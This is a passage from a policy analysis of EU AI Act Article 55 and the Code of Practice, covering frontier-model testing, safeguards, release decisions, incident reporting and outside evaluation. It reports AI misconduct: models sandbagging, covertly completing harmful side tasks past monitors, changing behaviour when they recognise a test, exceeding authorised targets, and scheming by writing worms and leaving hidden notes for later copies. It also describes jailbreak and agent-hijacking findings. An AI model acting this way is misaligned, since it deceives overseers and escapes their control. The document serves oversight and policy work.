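When a test is saturated, the company also has to decide what an unclear result means. In Anthropic's test of running online influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test seemed saturated and the model was influencing simulated people. Both reasons are fair, but Anthropic treats the same model as having reached its tier for known biological weapons even though it isn't certain that the model has. Under that approach, the model would also count as having reached the manipulation tier until a better test showed that it hadn't.

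A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. To check for this, Anthropic had an AI grader read 800 transcripts from tests of Mythos 5.1, 500 on biology and 300 on hacking. None scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. By the rule of three, visible sandbagging probably occurred in fewer than 0.4% of such runs, if the grader would have recognised it.

The weak point is that the grader might not have recognised deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). In a separate test, Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitoring model. It succeeded 16% to 17% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and about 25% of the time when it couldn't. This shows that a transcript can look innocent when the model is hiding something, but not that the model sandbagged, because hiding a task on instruction is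 different from choosing to fail a test. Fine-tuning the model on correct solutions is a stronger check, because a model that has been hiding an ability may improve suddenly after a few examples.

A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is probably the hardest problem to correct for, because it can push a result in either direction. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In one simulated conversation spanning many months, the model gave a user emotional support. It behaved well and nobody mentioned grading, but the tool indicated that the model regarded the conversation as a graded exercise. In other cases, the model seemed to recognise a test of whether it would refuse, decided that the setting was fake and complied. Recognition may have made the model look safer in the first case and more dangerous in the others.

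The problem has grown with newer models. Anthropic's audit found signs that recognising a test had influenced a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the company barely estimated how the model's behaviour had changed, as cheema pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The true share may be higher, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists undetected test recognition among its limitations.

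One way to measure the effect is to run the same test with and without a hint that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added sentence told it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence only reduced Fable 5.1's cheating from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, if a company published such paired results for its main safety tests, readers could judge how far to discount a good score.

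### Whether standardised protocols exist

Article 55 requires "standardised protocols and tools". Something close to a shared protocol for simple automated tests has existed since July 2026, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network is made up of government institutes from ten members, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The paper builds on guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, and tells testers to define what they want to measure, check that the benchmark measures it, record every setting, report the uncertainty and read the transcripts of failed runs.

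The network advises testers to try out instructions and tools on one set of tasks and report results from another, because otherwise they may tune the model to the test. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score. A bank of 200 tasks would then leave 40 to 60 for the score. If the model failed all of them, its true success rate could still be about 5% to 7%, so ruling out a danger takes a much larger test bank than it might first seem.

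The document does not cover agent tasks, adversarial testing, trials with people, or tests of a model's tendencies. It also does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. For agent tasks and trials with people, it refers readers to guidance from other organisations, but it names none for adversarial testing, the one method Article 55 specifically requires. The members plan further documents, with particular attention to agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

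The network's advice has no legal force either, and the EU does not appear to have published a formal standard for testing general-purpose models. European standards bodies have concentrated on the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Companies can already be certified against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how an organisation manages AI and does not specify how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

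A workable reading of "standardised" in Article 55 is that the provider must write its protocol down, apply it consistently and use shared methods where they exist. If the word meant "in line with a formal standard", nobody could comply with that part of the article today. According to the network, testers comparing models should always mark the answers in the same way, but they may need different instructions and settings to get the best performance from each model. A future standard could therefore fix the tasks, the marking and the reporting, and leave testers free to improve elicitation.

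Common reporting rules would be the easiest place to start. In the comparison of eight companies, OpenAI reported hacking results based on 12 attempts per challenge, while Google DeepMind used between 10 and 50. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, it has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Two companies could publish those figures for equally capable models, and a reader would think one model was twice as dangerous as the other. Without waiting for a formal standard, the AI Office could prevent this by asking every provider to report the success rate per attempt, the number of attempts and the number of separate tasks.

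## Mitigating risk, deciding on release and monitoring afterwards

A provider whose model has reached a risk tier can make the model less dangerous, limit who can use it, or keep it off the market. Signatories of the Code of Practice have to justify that choice to the AI Office and keep reviewing it after release, because users will find weaknesses that testers missed.

### Five kinds of mitigation

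A provider can start reducing risk before training, by leaving papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data. The filter has to be precise, because vaccine researchers need much of the same material. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this filtering was effective and selective in open-weight models that work with proteins, but that its effect may not last once somebody fine-tunes the model.

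Refusal training works against ordinary misuse, but people look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

Filters are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The difference between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is in their filters, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card. A provider can replace a filter without retraining the model, so filters are the quickest safeguard to repair.

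Staged access addresses the risk from unknown users. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI at first limited Astra to defensive security work, such as checking code for flaws, and would give vetted users broader access later. This gives defenders a head start, though a vetted customer can still be dishonest or lose a password.

The last mitigation is to guard the weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model without its filters and access limits. Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to name the attackers they intend to withstand. At a minimum, these include insiders and an outside group comparable to ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million. The Code's definition of insiders also covers AI models, because a model might copy out its own weights. Appendix 4 lists measures such as encryption,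 background checks and limits on who can access the weights. That €1 million budget is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more, but a signatory has to plan for such a service only if it expects one to attack.

Layers of safeguards help because an attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose a filter catches 95% (an invented figure) of the attempts that get past refusal training. With Astra, 8.5% of attempts get past refusal training, so 8.5% × 5% = 0.425% succeed. With the older model, 41% × 5% = 2.05% succeed. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 87% with the older model and 35% with Astra. If the provider also closes the account after ten attempts, the chance with Astra falls to 4%. Watching accounts can therefore matter as much as improving the model. The calculation assumes that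 attempts are independent, which is wrong if somebody finds a jailbreak that works on every request.

### What a provider loses by publishing the weights

Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its refusals and run it without the filters. The provider cannot vet users, close accounts or see what people do with the model. Of the five mitigations, only data filtering still works, and AISI's result suggests that a determined user may be able to undo it.

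Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of adversarial testers, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the institute's testers found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models are useful. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, safeguards on a closed model give defenders roughly half a year to fix their software before criminals can download a similarly capable model. That time is still valuable, particularly if defenders can use the closed model in the meantime.

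The Code exempts signatories from the duty under Commitment 6 to protect a model if it is less capable than one the public can already download, since a criminal would gain nothing by stealing it. The duty also ends when the provider publishes the weights, but signatories must still have appropriate safety mitigations and take the release strategy into account when choosing them. One mitigation the Code gives as an example is withholding the weights at first.

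### Three ways to write a mitigation duty

If lawmakers only list required measures, such as a filter, a regulator can easily check whether a company has them, but a filter that blocks ten words would meet the requirement.

They could instead require a level of robustness, such as skilled testers failing to find a general jailbreak in 40 hours. That would let the regulator compare companies. But the result depends on who the testers are and what tools they have, and somebody still has to explain why 40 hours is enough.

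A rule could instead require the provider to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is the right thing to test, and it allows a harmless model to go without expensive safeguards. But it relies on the provider's own uncertain estimate of the harm.

The Code combines all three. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, the mitigations under Commitment 5 are meant to make the risk acceptable. They must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but the Code gives no figure for this, and the measures it lists are only examples. Commitment 6 comes closer to a compulsory list, because a signatory may replace a security measure in Appendix 4 only with one that achieves the same objective, and must justify the change.

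Under Appendix 3.3, the more a provider's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider has to test it. If a model can do little in biology, its biology filter needs only a light check. If a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, only the filter and the model's refusals prevent this, so testers should attack both as hard as a real adversary would. The provider must also consider how likely the safeguard is to weaken in future.

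This combination is sensible, but a regulator needs a way to measure "sufficiently robust". The AI Office could ask each provider to report how long outside experts took to defeat its safeguards, for which kinds of request and with what tools. It would not have to set a pass mark.

### How long safeguards hold

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, has the best figures of this kind. It compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of request, the later one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak. Davies said the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

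The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is close to the previous year's seven hours, but the two figures don't establish a trend, because the models and possibly the kinds of request were different. Attack methods have also improved. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces general jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so testers may now achieve more in an hour than they did in 2025.

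Protection against jailbreaks also varies by subject. AISI's testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but only ten minutes for other harmful content. A provider's strong result for biology is therefore weak evidence that its model resists misuse for fraud. More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. In Davies's data, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and he credits gains in resistance to engineering effort.

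A safeguard that takes six hours of expert work to break would stop most people who act on impulse, but not a professional gang. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, other people can use it in minutes. How quickly the provider notices and fixes the vulnerability then matters more than how long the safeguard held. AISI tells companies about the vulnerabilities it finds so that they can fix them.

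### The decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may develop, use or sell a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. A company could therefore have to stop work on a model that it never meant to release.

If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company has to restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It adds mitigations and repeats the whole assessment, starting with identifying the risks. The repetition matters because a new safeguard can create new problems. For example, a model trained never to reveal dangerous reasoning may end up hiding its reasoning from the people monitoring it.

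The company decides for itself whether to release the model. It must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but it does not have to wait for a reply, so officials may not see its case for release until launch day. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. For a model released on Thursday 3 September 2026, the full report could arrive as late as 24 September.

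The Model Report has to contain:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how it expects people to use it;
- a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test;
- the risk with mitigations in place, compared with the risk from the fully elicited model;
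- the mitigations and their limitations;
- available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there were none;
- what the company plans to do with the model over the next six months.

The third item may be the most useful to a regulator. A company that writes "this holds unless open-weight models match our hacking scores" has told officials what to watch for and will struggle to argue later that the change did not matter. The random examples also help, because the company cannot select only its model's best behaviour. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

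### A real release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. The card is public, and the AI Office may have seen more in a confidential Model Report. In California, a system card can serve as the transparency report the law requires at release.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the highest cyber tier in its framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is a strong part of the card because the company accepted a conclusion that went against its own interests. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, isolated its training and testing more strictly, and required it to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. Monitors now watch all of Astra's tool use and can page a person to stop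 it. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet these rules.

In the biology section, OpenAI also accounts for refusals. Astra scored 63% in one test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% warning level that OpenAI had set based on experts' answers. Many of the answers marked wrong were refusals. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, and OpenAI kept the safeguards for its High biology tier.

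The case that Astra falls short of the Critical biology tier is weaker. OpenAI relied on four tests, and Astra stayed below the warning level in all of them. But three of the tests were new, and their warning levels, which OpenAI calls preliminary, came from internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests also measure the danger only indirectly. For example, one asks the model to predict how small changes affect a well-studied human protein.

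OpenAI also had to assume that Astra was not deliberately underperforming. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests and hide it, the company's monitors often missed the deception, and OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. There is no sign that Astra did this in the biology tests. But this limitation weakens every conclusion in the card that relies on a low score, and OpenAI could have said so beside the biology results.

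OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents monitoring as an extra layer of protection but reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The layer is still useful, because monitors that saw the model's actions did much better than those that saw only its written reasoning. AISI tested some of the relevant abilities before release, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing those limits in the card, though it released the model despite them.

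The least convincing claim is that Astra stays within its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test the company built after the Hugging Face break-in, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. Six days after release, OpenAI added to the card that observing no failures does not establish reliability. On 28 September, the AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the victim relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests were different, so both results can be true, and together they suggest that OpenAI had fixed the behaviour it tested for but not the wider tendency to exceed instructions.

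Releasing Astra in stages still looks defensible, because the company assumed the worst about hacking and restricted the model accordingly. The argument about the model's own behaviour needed more outside testing before launch.

### Monitoring and new assessments

AISI's September finding is the kind of evidence that can reopen a release decision under the Code. A signatory has to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code's examples include:

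- a condition that the company itself said would defeat its justification has come true;
- the model has gained abilities through more training, new tools or more computing time;
- people use the model in materially different ways;
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- better test methods or other findings suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

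If the company deliberately changes the model, it has to finish the new assessment before the changed version goes on the market. In other cases it has a "reasonable" time to finish, and then five business days to send the AI Office the update.

These distinctions can be hard to apply, as Astra shows. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Dots are arguably a material change in how people use Astra, which would call for an update to the report. But the rule that the update must be finished before launch applies to changes to the model itself, and dots run on the same model. OpenAI could therefore argue that it was free to launch them and update the report afterwards.

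Even if nothing goes wrong, signatories must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. Astra's update would be due by early March 2027. Signatories can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe.

A provider has to monitor the model after release to notice such changes. The Code suggests collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Signatories must also monitor the model in their own products and give outside researchers access to it. A provider of open weights can search forums but cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers.

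### One incident under four sets of rules

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce systemic risk, and incident reporting was among the three measures that stood out. Reporting deadlines vary considerably, as a hypothetical case illustrates.

A hospital group that operates in France, California, New York and Illinois uses an AI agent to test the security of one network. On Monday 1 March 2027, the agent leaves that network, ignores commands to stop and shuts down systems at several hospitals. A patient dies. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March, the group sends the model's provider logs that make the cause fairly clear. The provider's engineers confirm the cause on Friday 12 March.

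| Rule | Why the incident is reportable | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness or reasonable suspicion of the model's role | 5 March, if the disruption is irreversible |
| Code, 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 8 March |
| Code, 10 days | A death | The same | 13 March |
| Code, 15 days | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | The same | 18 March |
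| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | Loss of control that causes death or injury | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 9 a.m. on 6 March |
| California, 15 days | The same | Discovery of the incident | 18 March, or 27 March if discovery means confirmation |

The New York wording comes from the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the Illinois rules from the Illinois General Assembly's text, and the California rules from AGORA's copy of the statute. If the agent has not been contained and more patients could die, all three states also require the provider to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the danger.

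The two-day rule is hard to apply because nobody may know by Friday whether the disruption is irreversible, but a careful provider would report by then anyway. The first report under the Code covers what happened, who was harmed and what the provider is doing about it. The full analysis of the cause can follow. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If it resolves this one on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June. These deadlines apply to signatories of the Code, while other providers must report "without undue delay" under Article 55.

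The American reporting duties depend heavily on who controlled the model. If criminals had directed the same attack, the provider would still have to report it under the Code. It probably wouldn't have to in any of the three states, because the model would have stayed under its user's control and one death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. Even 60 deaths might not create a duty to report, since the definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only when no human meaningfully supervises the model.

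California's longer deadline gives a company time to rule out a false alarm, but a warning that arrives after two weeks does little to help another hospital running the same agent. A short early report followed by a fuller one, as in the Code, seems better than a single report that is either slow or rushed.

The reports may still not reach the people who need them. All three states exempt the reports from public-records laws, and California will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in January 2027. Its agencies may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state bodies, but the statute does not mention other developers. A developer whose model has the same weakness may therefore learn about it only from the news, even though an incident with a similar model can require a new assessment under the Code.

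## Deciding whether outside experts must test the model

OpenAI based its decision to release GPT-6 Astra mainly on its own tests, and other companies decide in much the same way. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code of Practice, signatories have promised to have outside experts test a new model in addition to their own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies. The laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require outside testing. Illinois does require a yearly audit, but the auditor does not have to run the model.

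### Why a company's own tests may not be enough

A company that finds its model has reached a risk tier has to pay for safeguards and may have to delay the launch. This incentive can affect the result even if nobody cheats. Testers make many small choices, such as which instructions to give the model and when to stop trying, and they are more likely to question an alarming score than a comforting one. Suppose a model has reached the tier, but any one version of the test has a 30% chance of missing this. If the versions err independently, a team that tries five and accepts the most favourable result has an 83% chance of clearing the model (1 − 0.7⁵). An outsider who chose one version beforehand would have a 30% chance of clearing it.

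Some of the expertise that testing requires is also hard for a company to hire. Few software firms employ people who have grown dangerous viruses, and no private company can collect classified weapon designs to write a good test of what a model knows about them. For this reason, Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear questions.

Colleagues tend to overlook the same things, too. If a model has 100 flaws and the company's testers find 80, a second team that is equally good but thinks quite differently would find 16 of the remaining 20, leaving four. If the second team used the same methods as the first, it might be unable to detect half of those 20, and would then find only eight, leaving 12. This is an argument for a different team, though not necessarily an outside one. A company could get some of the benefit by keeping its testers apart from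 the people who built the model.

Even if a company tests its own model honestly and well, regulators and rivals have little reason to believe its results. A developer that suspects its competitors of skimping on tests will be tempted to skimp too. Outside testing is probably the cheapest way to make a careful company's claims credible, provided the tester is independent.

### The objections and how far the replies go

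Outside testing gives more people access to material that would be dangerous if it leaked. A tester checking whether the model will help with weapons needs a version without refusals, and keeps a record of what it produces. If a provider uses five outside teams and each has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is almost 5%. The provider can reduce this risk by making testers work on its own servers, and the Code lets it turn away evaluators with poor security. These measures protect the weights fairly well but do less to protect what the testers learn, because the provider can punish a leak under a confidentiality agreement but can't undo it. Outside tests can also cause accidents. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a simulated network and affected real organisations while AISI, an outside tester, was testing it.

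Companies also worry about delay. The Code's example of 20 business days is a long time in this industry. Testing can begin on an early version while training continues, so the launch doesn't have to wait the full 20 days, but the outside experts are then testing a version that the company won't sell. A full test of an early version followed by a short repeat on the final one seems a reasonable compromise, although any large changes the company makes in the last few weeks won't get a full test.

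Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. If testing for one risk took ten specialists 20 days, at an invented rate of €1,500 a day each, it would cost €300,000. Testing for all four of the Code's compulsory risks would cost €1.2 million, or 2.4% of a €50 million training run. The cost matters more to a company that updates its model every month, which would pay €14.4 million a year if every update needed all the tests. It also matters to a small firm whose harmless translation model crosses the compute threshold. These are good reasons to exempt models that add no new danger, but they do little to justify leaving the most capable ones untested.

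The shortage of testers is harder to answer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier model developers, wrote that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that a lack of technical standards led assessors to design their studies inconsistently. The Forum's members would pay for compulsory tests, but independent researchers say much the same.

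How bad the shortage is depends on how many models the law covers. If 15 providers each release two new models a year and each model needs tests for four risks, that makes 120 tests. If a team can do ten a year, Europe would need about 12 good teams. That seems achievable within a few years, since a legal duty would give people a reason to set them up. If 300 models a year needed tests, it would take 120 teams, and demand alone won't produce that many quickly, because AI companies want to hire the same skilled people, usually for more money.

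A poor outside test may be worse than none if it makes people less careful. A headline that independent experts have examined a model sounds reassuring even if they had only ten days and no access to the version without safeguards. Testers can address this by publishing how long they had, what they could see and what they couldn't finish, as METR and AISI have done. Regulators can make good use of these details, but customers and journalists will mostly remember that somebody tested the model.

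Finally, the provider and the outside testers may each rely on the other. The provider releases the model because the testers raised no alarm, while the testers assume that the provider has checked everything they weren't asked to examine. The law can leave the final decision with the provider, as the Code does, and testers should never have to approve a release. But it is easier to assign legal responsibility than to change people's habits. After an accident, a provider would surely mention its outside testers, and New York's law leaves a developer free to argue that someone else was responsible.

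The shortage of testers and the risk of false reassurance are the two most serious objections, because a compulsory rule could make both worse. If a law creates more demand for testing than good testers can meet, bad testers will enter the field.

### What outside testers have found

In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported in September that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is close to an ideal case for outside testing, since the flaws were specific and serious, and the company had missed them but could fix them quickly.

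AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks is a second example, since OpenAI's own test of whether the model goes beyond authorised targets had produced no failures. But the finding came weeks after release, too late to influence the decision to launch.

The system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, contains a more ambiguous case. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version and advised Anthropic not to release it, even for internal use, because it schemed so often in Apollo's tests. Among other things, the model had tried to write self-spreading computer worms and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Anthropic said that it had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and had since largely corrected it. Apollo therefore didn't discover a problem that Anthropic had wholly missed, but it did put a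 blunt opinion on the public record, which Anthropic's own staff might have phrased more gently. The case also shows a drawback of testing early, since Apollo's findings applied to a version that nobody could buy.

In other cases, outside testers have added little. METR's short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on Anthropic's own information, and AISI ran out of time to finish testing Astra as an agent before launch. There is little reason to blame the testers in either case.

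Outside experts have done best at finding jailbreaks and security flaws. These are easy to recognise once found, a fresh mind helps, and ordinary access is often enough. Outside experts have done worst at estimating the upper limit of a model's abilities, because that takes time, computing power and knowledge of how the company trained the model. A legislator who could require only one kind of outside test should therefore probably start with attacks on the safeguards and tests of the model's behaviour. Capability tests are just as important, but they are worth requiring only if the testers get much better access.

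Companies often decide whether the public hears about an outside test, so the published record is selective, and it's unclear which way that biases it. All of these tests were also voluntary. They show that outsiders can find problems when the company wants them to, but a company that resents the test might cooperate as little as possible.

Outsiders can also compare companies with each other, which no company could credibly do for its rivals. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight companies, including on the Code's requirements for outside evaluators. The comparison didn't require the companies' permission, so it could include some that never signed the Code, such as Meta and DeepSeek. But it can only cover what companies publish, so a company that hired excellent testers without disclosing it would do badly.

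### From the first draft to Appendix 3.5

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The testers could include the AI Office and appropriate outside evaluators. They could also review the company's own evidence, and the draft provided for independent testing after release.

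The Decoder pointed out that this went beyond the AI Act, since recital 114 allows either internal or external testing. It also asked whether the AI Office had the expertise. The drafters had similar doubts and invited comments on who would count as an appropriate evaluator, when outside assessment might be counterproductive, and how the Code should account for the industry's immaturity.

Companies cited recital 114 to argue that the Act leaves the choice between internal and external testing to the provider, so a code meant to explain the Act could encourage external testing but shouldn't require it. This is a fair reading of the recital, but the Code is voluntary. In practice, though, it has become the starting point even for companies that don't sign.

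By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had narrowed third-party evaluation and added a grace period until November 2025, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). The law firm Slaughter and May noted that some industry bodies still objected to "burdensome" external risk assessments.

The final text of July 2025 is firmer than the first draft in that it drops the word "sufficient" and the grace period. Unless an exception applies, qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. But the final text is also weaker than the first draft, because Appendix 3.5 covers only model evaluations. The company doesn't have to let the evaluators judge whether its overall case for release is convincing. It could commission an excellent outside test of its biology safeguards and draw a weak conclusion from it, and no outsider would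 have to comment before launch.

### The exception for a "similarly safe or safer" model

A signatory doesn't need an outside test if the new model is about as safe as one that it can already treat as safe. Appendix 2, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, sets this out in two steps. The company first needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
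- The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference model. It must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the particular danger, apart from small increases that add no material risk. There must also be no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. The company must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

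The rule makes sense for a model that is a smaller, cheaper version of one that outsiders have already tested. It saves money and keeps scarce testers free for models that might be dangerous. The rule also applies to each risk separately, so a model that is much better at hacking but no better at biology needs an outside test only for hacking.

Its first weakness is that a reference model that was on sale before July 2025 may never have had an outside test, or even the full assessment that the Code now requires. Such models are far behind the frontier by late 2026, so this weakness matters less each month.

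A company could go without outside testing for longer by releasing a series of small updates. If each new version scores 2% higher than the one before, and the company treats each increase as too small to matter, the score will be 22% higher after ten increases (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22), though outsiders may have tested only the first version. A strict regulator could object that a version which skipped the outside test hasn't completed the full assessment and so can't serve as the reference for the next one. The text supports that reading, because it describes such models as having exempted or reduced parts of the assessment. The AI Office should confirm this reading. It could also require companies to measure every new version against the last one that outsiders tested.

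The benchmarks are another weakness. If both models answer 98% of the questions correctly, the company can report equal scores even if the new model is much more capable. The rule about "known" differences has a similar problem, because a company won't know about a new tendency it hasn't looked for. Outside testers have been most useful for finding such unexpected tendencies.

If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. If that happened on 1 March 2027, the newer model could stay on the market without an outside test until 1 September. The company would still have to update its risk assessment if the discovery undermined it, but six months is a long time to go without an outside test.

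### The exception for a failed search

The second exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators but can't appoint any. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint any, it can proceed without them, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

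Some exception of this kind is unavoidable while testers are scarce. Without it, a company could lose months because two or three organisations were busy. But the company controls most of what determines whether its search for testers succeeds. It can offer too little money, demand silence about the results or ask for a start date that nobody can meet. It also judges whether the applicants are qualified.

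The word "early" matters because the call for applicants and the test both take time. For a launch on Monday 1 March 2027, a test lasting 20 business days has to begin by 1 February. A call that stays open for 20 business days before the test has to begin by 4 January, and even that leaves no time to compare applicants, check their security or sign a contract. A company that publishes its call five weeks before launch won't have enough time, even if it acts in good faith. Three months before launch would be a more realistic starting point.

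The Code is also vague about what a company must do after a failed search. Allowing for extra uncertainty could mean widening the safety margin, slowing the release or adding a sentence to the Model Report. In the earlier example of a cyber tier set at 60, a model that reached 55 after the usual allowances might count as over the limit if the company had to add another eight points for the lack of outside evaluators. The Code doesn't require such a number. The AI Office could ask for one, along with the text of the call, the budget offered and the reasons for rejecting each applicant. Small and medium-sized companies can already ask the office for help finding evaluators, and a shared list of qualified ones would make the exception harder for any company to use.

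### New York drops an audit and Illinois keeps one

American legislators have argued mostly about audits of the company, and the central question was again whether capable outsiders exist. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, originally wanted laboratories to have a third party review their safety plan.

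The version of the bill that the New York State Senate printed on 3 June 2025 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents, and the developer would have published the signed report with appropriate redactions. The audit would have covered every duty in that section of the bill, including having appropriate safeguards and not releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An auditor could hardly have judged compliance with those two duties without examining test results, and perhaps the model. The audit requirement would have come closer to outside testing than any current US state law does.

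The clause no longer appears in the version dated 9 June, six days later, which is printed as New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The legislature passed the bill without the clause that month. The dates of both versions come from Open States' legislative record.

MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) attributed the removal to concerns about cost and effectiveness. It is unclear who asked for it. Most of the well-known lobbying against the RAISE Act came afterwards. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) called for a veto. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained about unclear definitions and a risk to smaller companies.

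Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, then campaigned for three months to weaken the bill (San Francisco Public Press, 2026). That pressure may explain what Governor Hochul changed in December, but it can't explain the loss of a clause that was already gone in June. In California, by contrast, the San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators dropped third-party audits from SB 53 after technology lobbyists complained about early versions.

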